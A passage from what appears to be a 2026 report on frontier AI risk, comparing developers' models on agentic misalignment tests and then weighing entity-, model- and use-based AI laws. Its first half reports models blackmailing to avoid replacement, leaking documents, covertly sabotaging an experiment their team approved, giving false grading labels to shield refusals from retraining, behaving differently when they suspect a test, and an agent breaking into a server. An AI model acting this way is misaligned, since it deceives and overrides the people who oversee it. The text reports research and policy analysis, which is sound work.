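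Other developers' models had not improved in the same way. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs and leaked documents in 98%. In a third, far-fetched scenario, it let a trapped executive die in every run. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 95%, 97% and 86%. DeepSeek's blackmail rate rose from 72% for the oldest of its four models to 99% for V4 Pro. Explicit safety instructions cut V4 Flash's rate from 95% to 10%, but V3.2 still blackmailed in 73% of runs with the same instructions.

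Lynch's group had found blackmail in models from nearly every company in 2025, but it had almost vanished from two companies' new models, at least in this test. Those companies used the same general method as for the earlier models, with more computing power, so the method doesn't make blackmail unavoidable. But the scenarios had been public for a year, so developers had time to study them.

### New scenarios

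*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 35 new scenarios, which combined five kinds of threat with seven industries, including finance and healthcare. A model doing routine office work might discover that its employer planned to shut it down or take away its access to data, and also find a chance to do something about it. Each model went through every scenario 25 times, for a total of 875 runs per model.

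Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of its runs, Grok 4.20 in 36.3%, DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so its score is a poor guide to DeepSeek's newer models. When the models faced neither a threat nor an opportunity, none misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs. Newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved less than their predecessors, while the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more than the full model.

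In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures other than blackmail. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and its human colleagues have decided to go ahead. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models from six developers.

Models from all six developers sometimes interfered with the experiment without permission, but they usually told the team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 each interfered in 11 runs, and Kimi hid it in one. Almost all the covert sabotage came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs.

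Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank models by how often they do it. By their error-bar method, a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Gemini's 11 cases in 20 runs give a range of 34% to 74% for its true rate. The difference between Gemini and the rest is therefore probably real in this scenario. GPT-5.5 interfered 7 times and GPT-5.4 interfered 5 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

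A ranking would also depend on the scenario. Four models appear in the May replication, *AM-Bench*, and two of the summer scenarios. The fourth scenario below measures harmful obedience more than agentic misalignment, because a company founder asks the agent to alter records that could be evidence of fraud.

| Model | Published blackmail scenario | 35 new scenarios | Interfered with an experiment | Altered evidence of fraud |
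|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.2% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4.2% | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 12.5% | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 62.1% | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the worst of the four by a wide margin in every column except the last, where both OpenAI models do worse. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19.

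One fault was much more common in Claude models. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which an AI had refused an order to cause distress in other AI systems or to help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to decide whether the AI had followed the order, but the researchers warned it that the company would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 82% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the warning, so that the wrong label would lead to this training instead, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

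That is good evidence that the Claude models were giving false labels to protect refusals they judged to be right. The motive is rather sympathetic, but a company that uses models to grade other models needs accurate labels. A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, partly because more of them declined to give a label. The comparison with other companies' models isn't quite fair, since every transcript showed a Claude model refusing a request on a subject that Claude models often treat as morally important.

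### How different are they really?

The companies look more alike in a broader survey, *The Shadow Self* (2026), which covers 21 models and 1,396 scenarios. In 41% of the scenarios, no model showed risky behaviour. Blackmail was rare, at about 1% or less for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Deception was common in models from all five companies. In scenarios about deception, the rate was 17% for Claude 4.5, 31% for Gemini 2.5, 34% for GPT-5 and 46% for DeepSeek V3.

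The highest of those four rates is less than three times the lowest. In *AM-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was about 300 times Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The models in the survey are older, which may explain some of the difference, but the largest gaps probably also depend on which situations the researchers chose. Claude 4.5 didn't do best at everything. In scenarios about violence or self-harm, its rate was 18%, compared with 14% for GPT-5.

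Zhang and colleagues found that no two of their ten models had the same pattern of weaknesses. If that holds for more dangerous failures, each additional developer would add another way for something to go wrong, as in the earlier example where developers' risks had separate causes. A company also couldn't assume its model is safe in a situation just because a rival's was.

### Why Claude stopped blackmailing people

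The most detailed explanation of these differences concerns Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked why the Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than Anthropic accidentally rewarding this sort of behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools.

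When a Claude 4 model was given control of an email account, it had little relevant safety training. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

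If they are right, models from different companies could share a tendency and still behave differently. Their pretraining text contains many of the same stories, but each developer decides which situations its safety training covers, and models may revert to behavior from those stories in situations that training leaves out.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on examples that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

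They had more success training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of imitation tests, even though the AI in the conversations had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. The resulting model also did better in the broader audits. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about AI behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Similar gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

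These experiments are the best evidence in this area that the builder matters. They compare versions of the same model, so neither scale nor a secret network design can explain the results. A developer with the same chips and pretrained model can get very different behaviour by choosing different training examples.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and mostly used smaller Claude models, caution that other companies may get different results. The replication's author left open what OpenAI had changed to get from 91% to 1%. Google's high rates are also hard to explain from outside. Lynch and colleagues point out that Google has published no account of how Gemini should behave comparable to Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. That could mean Google has done less work on the problem, but a company can also train a model on unpublished rules. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*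 (2026) reports failure rates above 85% for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen 3 family, and much lower rates for the GPT-5 series. It, too, suggests differences in alignment training as a cause.

### Removing a skill from the training data

A developer can also limit what a model is able to do, whatever it is inclined to do. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

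Its predecessor had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The unfiltered version gained 57.5 points over the older model, and the precautions removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Most of the skill probably came with general programming ability, since much of what it takes to write software well is also what it takes to break it.

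Filtering is still one of the few precautions available to an open-weight developer, which loses most of its control over a model once it is released. But people who download Kimi can modify it, and some may train it on the material Moonshot filtered out. Moonshot may not have acted only out of caution, since a week earlier the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

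### Does the model know it is a test?

The low scores for Claude and GPT models would be misleading if those models behaved well only because they recognized that they were being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Lynch's group looked for it in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it decided it was in a test.

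Those figures show a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Later work examined the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the standard test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes finding patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in the model's activations before it wrote anything in the blackmail scenario. When researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, at a rate of about 7% according to Lynch and colleagues.

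Seven per cent is much worse than zero but far below the 96% for Claude Opus 4. If the researchers removed the model's awareness completely, most of the improvement was real. But they may have removed only part of the awareness, and interfering with a model's activations can have side effects.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from its blackmail tests of Claude Haiku 4.5: the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company didn't trust its behaviour in the tests to represent what it would do in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason, and notes that researchers have found this awareness of being tested in both open-weight and closed models.

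Models don't always behave better when they show awareness of being tested. In the summer study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It hid its sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it treated the scenario as fiction and played the villain. Evaluation awareness may therefore make some companies' scores too low and others' too high, by unknown amounts.

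### Training for the exam

Developers may also have trained their models on the tests, or on very similar ones. Anthropic did this with two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In *AM-Bench*, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs, compared with 0.2% for Sonnet 4.6, which had no such training.

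Models that never trained on imitation tests may still have read about the real ones, because the 2025 scenarios are widely available online. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that no model acted harmfully in a rerun of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios, and recommends harder, less public ones. The familiar scenarios may have missed misbehavior by GPT-5.4, which scored at most 1% on them and 12.5% on the new ones. The new scenarios don't seem to be harsher in general, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on them than on the published ones.

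Scenarios can also be unfair because of how researchers found them. Lynch and colleagues refined the research-sabotage scenario mainly by trying it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be especially likely to make those two misbehave. But Opus 4.5 hid nothing in 20 runs, and Gemini also had the highest rate in *AM-Bench*, which academic researchers wrote separately. The tuning casts more doubt on the low scores, since a search aimed at GPT-5.5 might have found a scenario in which it did as badly as Gemini. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to build a fixed set of scenarios that favours no developer.

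### How far the improvement reaches

Even allowing for all this, some of the improvement is probably real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost perfectly in scenarios that were still unpublished when Anthropic trained it, and Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's behaviour with conversations that looked nothing like the tests. Models from every developer show some tendency to act against the people they work for, and developers can reduce it. This fits the weak form of the method view but, like the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, can't show whether the strong form is true.

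How far the improvement extends is much less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never misbehaved in *AM-Bench*, interfered with the experiment in more than half of its runs and gave false labels in most of its grading attempts. The model that strayed outside the British cybersecurity test was a later one, Claude Mythos 5.

That test may have exposed a different kind of fault. An AI that blackmails someone to avoid replacement is acting out a familiar story, and giving it better stories and better reasons seems to help. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its task may have learned to do so in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's agents apparently did. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. METR attributed the low risk at Anthropic much more to the models' limited abilities than to alignment training.

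## Laws that apply to firms, to models or to uses

Anyone drafting a law to reduce these dangers has to decide whom it applies to. Entity-based regulation applies to an organisation because of one of its features, such as how much it spends on AI research. Model-based regulation applies because of a feature of the model, usually its training compute. Use-based regulation applies when somebody uses AI for a particular purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan, regardless of which model they use or who made it.

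All three kinds of law are familiar outside AI. A bank faces stricter rules once it is large enough, a drug company needs approval for each new drug, and a landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not they used a computer to do it.

A law's trigger, the feature that brings somebody under it, is separate from what the law requires. For example, a law could apply to a company because the company once trained a very large model, but regulate how it vets its staff.

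### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws about the most advanced AI should apply mainly to the large companies that develop it. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms make frontier systems.

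They think training compute is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a later amendment limited it to those whose training compute cost at least $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

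A Microsoft research paper, perhaps by accident, gave o1-mini's size as about 100 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly eleven times the amount used to train leading models at the time. The bill would therefore almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to work on an answer, and training compute doesn't measure that improvement.

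Counting the compute used to train a model is getting harder. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, and a regulator has to decide whether to count the compute the first model used. Similar questions arise when a training run crashes and restarts, and may arise if future models keep learning from their users. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in the other. A company near the compute threshold could also arrange its training to stay just below it.

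A law could instead apply to any model with a clearly dangerous ability or tendency. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that companies would then have a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem, because most of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI comes from companies that looked for it.

Their other main argument is that some risks aren't properties of any model. A spy might steal a training method, an insider might sabotage a company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the procedure meant to prevent such things. A company might also own two models that could be dangerous together even if neither was dangerous alone, such as a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some.

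The incidents of 2026 support this argument better than the hypothetical examples do. The break-in at Hugging Face came partly from the model's tendency to cheat and partly from how OpenAI ran and monitored its tests. Better rules about the model would have dealt only with the cheating.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps updating, but badly for an open-weight model, which is much more like the drug once it has been released.

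Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider how companies might get round a law for large developers. A developer could split its research budget among several subsidiaries, but bank regulators already look at who controls a group of companies, and so few companies would be candidates for the law that the trick would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may become cheap. If a company far behind the frontier could make a model that helps people build biological weapons, the law would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond investing heavily in society's defences.

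A law of this kind applies to every firm that spends more than a set amount. Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, would have the same duties as xAI, which has a failing one, and a new company would be covered as soon as it spent enough. Such a law is compatible with the method view as long as the method is so expensive that few organisations can use it, because spending is then a rough test of who is using the method on a dangerous scale. The test would no longer work if somebody could train an equally dangerous model for $10 million.

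People who hold the builder view can support such a law too, because it could make every large developer take the precautions that the careful ones already take. If the strong form of the method view is right, the law would reduce the danger much less, because a company could obey every disclosure rule and still cause a catastrophe.

### The case for rules about models

Some dangers do come from the model itself. If a model can help somebody make a nerve agent, it can still do so after its developer has sold it, gone bankrupt or lost it to thieves. A regulator also can't tell from a company's research budget which of its projects is dangerous.

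Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to arrange for the chips. It can't yet test the model's abilities. A law based on training compute can therefore apply while there is still time to take precautions.

The regression study by Mertens and colleagues gives this approach some support. It found that compute explained most of the progress at the frontier, so a high threshold should pick out the strongest models fairly well. But efficiency varied 41-fold within companies, so a model trained with only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP might match another from the same company trained with 10^26. Compute therefore seems a decent way to find the companies at the frontier but a bad way to rank individual models.

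European lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated. According to recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it is an initial threshold that officials should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with tests of what models can do. A model that crosses it is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines let a company contest that presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds. These provisions answer much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism, but only if the Commission keeps the threshold up to date and uses its power to make exceptions.

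Spending is also harder to measure than their proposal suggests. Their definition of the research that counts depends partly on whether a company has the "express or foreseeable aim" of making models that reason about as well as people. A company that buys $3 billion of chips for both its search engine and its AI research has to decide how much of the cost counts as research, and in which year. These accounting choices and the definition of compute matter much less for a company far above the threshold than for one close to it.

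### The case for rules about uses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, which suggests regulating how it is used. The same model can suggest a recipe or a dose of insulin, and only the second needs a special rule. Rules about use also cover dangerous systems that no law on frontier models would cover, such as the sepsis tool, which needed a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute.

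Laws are also easier to enforce against users than against some developers. A French hospital that runs a foreign open-weight model is subject to French and EU law, even if the developer ignores EU regulators. The agencies that supervise hospitals and banks already know what harmful mistakes look like there, and regulating uses leaves developers free to experiment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best objection to regulating uses is that users can't do much about misalignment. Misalignment develops during training, and an office that buys an agent can't realistically find out whether it would blackmail the staff. Rules about uses also do little to stop deliberate misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack is already willing to break the law.

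They also argue that use-based rules can be the most burdensome. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. The bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions, so a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because it affects who sees the advertisement.

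That complaint about HB 1709 is fair, but a legislator could address much of it by limiting the law to final decisions. A narrower law would still need a list of risky uses, and people will find harmful uses that aren't on it.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the duties for these uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards.

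In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that, even with the extra time, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay makes use-based rules look less like the light and simple option, though it doesn't prove they are a mistake. Rules for hospitals, employers and banks need far more detail than a compute threshold, which fits in one line of a statute.

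### The laws as of December 2026

The laws now on the books mostly use compute, and the American ones add revenue.

| Law | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption; the Commission can designate other models | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
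| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California's and New York's | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

By the usual rule of thumb, the American threshold is enough compute to train a model of about 910 billion parameters.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out when a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. A company with such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

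A handful of companies made models of this kind when the European Commission explained the threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. In 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the number without a new law. Yet in April 2026, when tens of models were about to cross the threshold, it still hadn't committed to updating it (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Ball and Ramakrishnan had predicted this weakness.

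California's law has two levels. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which addresses one complaint about earlier thresholds. A frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

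A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A committee of the California State Assembly added the revenue test in July 2025 to exempt small startups, initially setting the threshold at $100 million.

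Whether SB 53 applies depends partly on the model, but many of its duties concern the company. The framework it requires has to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased model parameters, though the law doesn't mention the theft of training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

The duties are fairly light. A company writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause if it explained why.

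The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and no such harm has emerged from the Hugging Face break-in. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI is large enough to fall under the law, but it might not have had to report the break-in, which was the most serious AI incident of the summer.

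The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different criterion, covering developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also counted some distilled models as frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law.

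The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no distillation clause and replaces the spending test with California's revenue test. It is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

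Illinois became the third state with such a law in the summer of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the requirement for independent audits the most notable addition. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

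Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws that could replace this arrangement. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would create a federal framework for overseeing frontier AI (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

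A Senate draft from September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, so the thresholds in the table might not last long.

### Four invented developers

Example developers show how these triggers differ. The first is an incumbent with $50 billion in revenue. It spends $20 billion a year on AI research, has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, and sells it worldwide.

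The second is an independent laboratory in California with $6 billion from investors and no revenue. It spends $2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only its own staff use the model.

The third is a small American team with $2 million. It downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses a further 10^24 FLOP to make it better at hacking, and publishes the result.

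The fourth is a company based outside the United States and the EU, with $200 million in revenue and a research budget of $400 million. It trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and lets anyone, including Europeans, download the weights.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk rules | California and New York | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | Covered | Full duties | Covered |
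| Laboratory without revenue | Probably not until it releases a model in the EU | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Small team | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign company | Covered, but hard to enforce | Not covered | Not covered |

Every law covers the incumbent. The laboratory is a frontier developer in California and New York, but it has no revenue, so it doesn't count as a large one. It therefore doesn't need a safety framework or have to report on risks from internal use, even though it only uses its models internally. New York's original spending test would have covered it.

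The Out of Control blog post *More on SB 53* points out that California's test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. A supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would have the full duties if it trained one model above the threshold. Legislators intended the test to spare poor startups those duties, but it also spares very rich ones, such as the laboratory with its $6 billion.

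The definitions in California and the EU leave out the small team. In California, its model counts as a frontier model because the total compute, including what went into the original, exceeds 10^26 FLOP. But a frontier developer must have used that much compute itself, and the team used only 1% of it. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and the team used 0.5%.

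A threshold low enough to cover the team would also cover many other people. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose at all, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. Most were presumably harmless. A trigger based on size or money probably could not identify this team in advance. Laws against hacking apply to anyone who uses the team's model to attack a computer, and rules about use apply if, say, a bank adopts the model.

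The foreign company comes under EU law because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based. The company needs a representative in the EU. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If the company ignores these rules, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million and try to restrict access to the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

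The company is below the thresholds in US state laws. If its next model passes 10^26 FLOP, New York's law will apply to the company wherever the model operates in the state, but it will have only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

The example of the foreign company is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with less than half the European compute threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one.

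Combining triggers would close some of these gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a law that applies to a company if it passes either a compute threshold or a spending threshold. If those thresholds were 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion, the laboratory would have the same duties as the incumbent. If regulators could also designate models by their abilities, as the Commission can, the law could cover the foreign company too, at least formally.

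### How falling costs widen the gaps

Suppose that a dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack on a power grid, first appears in a model that takes 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Mertens and colleagues estimated that shared progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 every two and a half years. If that rate continues and the price of each operation halves over the same period, training a model with the same skill would cost about $6.7 million two and a half years later.

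| Years after the first model | Compute needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| 2.5 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $6.7 million |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $440,000 |

After two and a half years, a new model with this skill is far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. After five years, it is below both thresholds, and a small business could pay to build it. Almost none of the organisations that could build it then would spend close to $1 billion on research. Progress might slow down, but distillation could also make the skill cheaper sooner.

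Meanwhile, as compute gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold. The threshold can therefore become both too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch smaller models that pose dangers once limited to the frontier. Raising it, as France and Germany wanted, helps with the first problem but worsens the second. A spending trigger avoids the first problem as long as staying at the frontier remains expensive, but it has the second from the start.

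California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. It also requires a state department to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. But the department is instructed to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier and at "well-resourced" developers, so its reviews are unlikely to extend the law to small teams.

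Rules for large developers are most useful early on, when only a few companies have models with a new and dangerous ability. The rules could require those companies to disclose the ability so that hospitals and power companies can start preparing. They would have to prepare quickly, because open-weight models are only months behind.

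## Acting against one company or limiting all of them

The new laws apply to every developer above a threshold, but much of what people have done about the danger has involved one company at a time. Protesters ask a firm to stop, the Pentagon drops a supplier, or a chief executive announces a pause. The effect of these actions depends heavily on what the other companies do next.

### What the world gains by removing the leader

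The usual objection to stopping one company is that another would take its place. In the simplest version of this argument, if the leader would build a dangerous system in 12 months and the next developer is 3 months behind, closing the leader delays the system by only 3 months.

On this reasoning, shutting down only Anthropic or only OpenAI would gain very little time, since their models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis almost simultaneously. Shutting down every company that keeps the weights of its best models private would gain roughly three to ten months, because open-weight models trail theirs by about that much.

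The subtraction assumes that the next developer's speed stays the same. A slightly better formula allows it to change:

delay = (T + g) / v − T

T is the number of months the leader would have needed, g is its lead in months, and v is the next developer's speed after the closure relative to both companies' earlier pace. The table uses T = 12 and g = 3, with invented values for v.

| What happens to the next developer | v | Months until the dangerous system | Delay |
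|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1 | 15 | 3 months |
| It has no leader to copy | 0.7 | 21.4 | 9.4 months |
| It gets some of the leader's staff and chips | 1.1 | 13.6 | 1.6 months |
| It gets most of them | 1.25 | 12 | None |

If the danger is one year away, shutting down the leading company brings it closer if the next developer speeds up by more than a quarter. If the danger is three years away, a speed-up of just over 8% cancels the delay from the shutdown, and a 30% slowdown delays the danger by almost 20 months. For distant dangers, a small lasting change in the rivals' speed therefore matters more than the leader's whole lead.

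### Reasons to expect a longer delay

Followers do copy leaders, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, and a company that distils Claude couldn't do so if Claude didn't exist. Nobody has measured how much slower followers would be without leaders to copy, so 0.7 is only a guess.

In 2023, some people argued more boldly that very few founders really believed in AGI, and that without them the industry would have sold chatbots and taken decades longer to reach AGI. The leading companies set out to build it when investors thought the idea was silly. A common reply is that people invent things once the necessary components become cheap. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, and cheap chips would similarly have led somebody to train large networks.

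The argument about founders was reasonable in 2015 but is weak now. Several Chinese companies and some of the richest American ones are training large models. A government that closed a laboratory because its AI was too powerful would also draw every other government's attention to how powerful AI can be.

Two companies can also agree to stop racing more easily than three can. If each company has an independent 60% chance of accepting a joint halt, all of them will accept 36% of the time when there are two companies, 22% when there are three and 8% when there are five. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, having fewer teams usually reduces the risk even without an agreement.

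The replacement argument also assumes that no further action follows the first closure. Suppose that closing one company directly delays AI development by three months and adds five percentage points to the chance of an agreement that delays every company by ten years. The second effect is worth six months on average, twice as much as the first. People who campaign against a single company often have something like this in mind. But nobody knows whether the closure would add five points or subtract five by making the other companies richer and more determined.

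### Reasons to expect a shorter one

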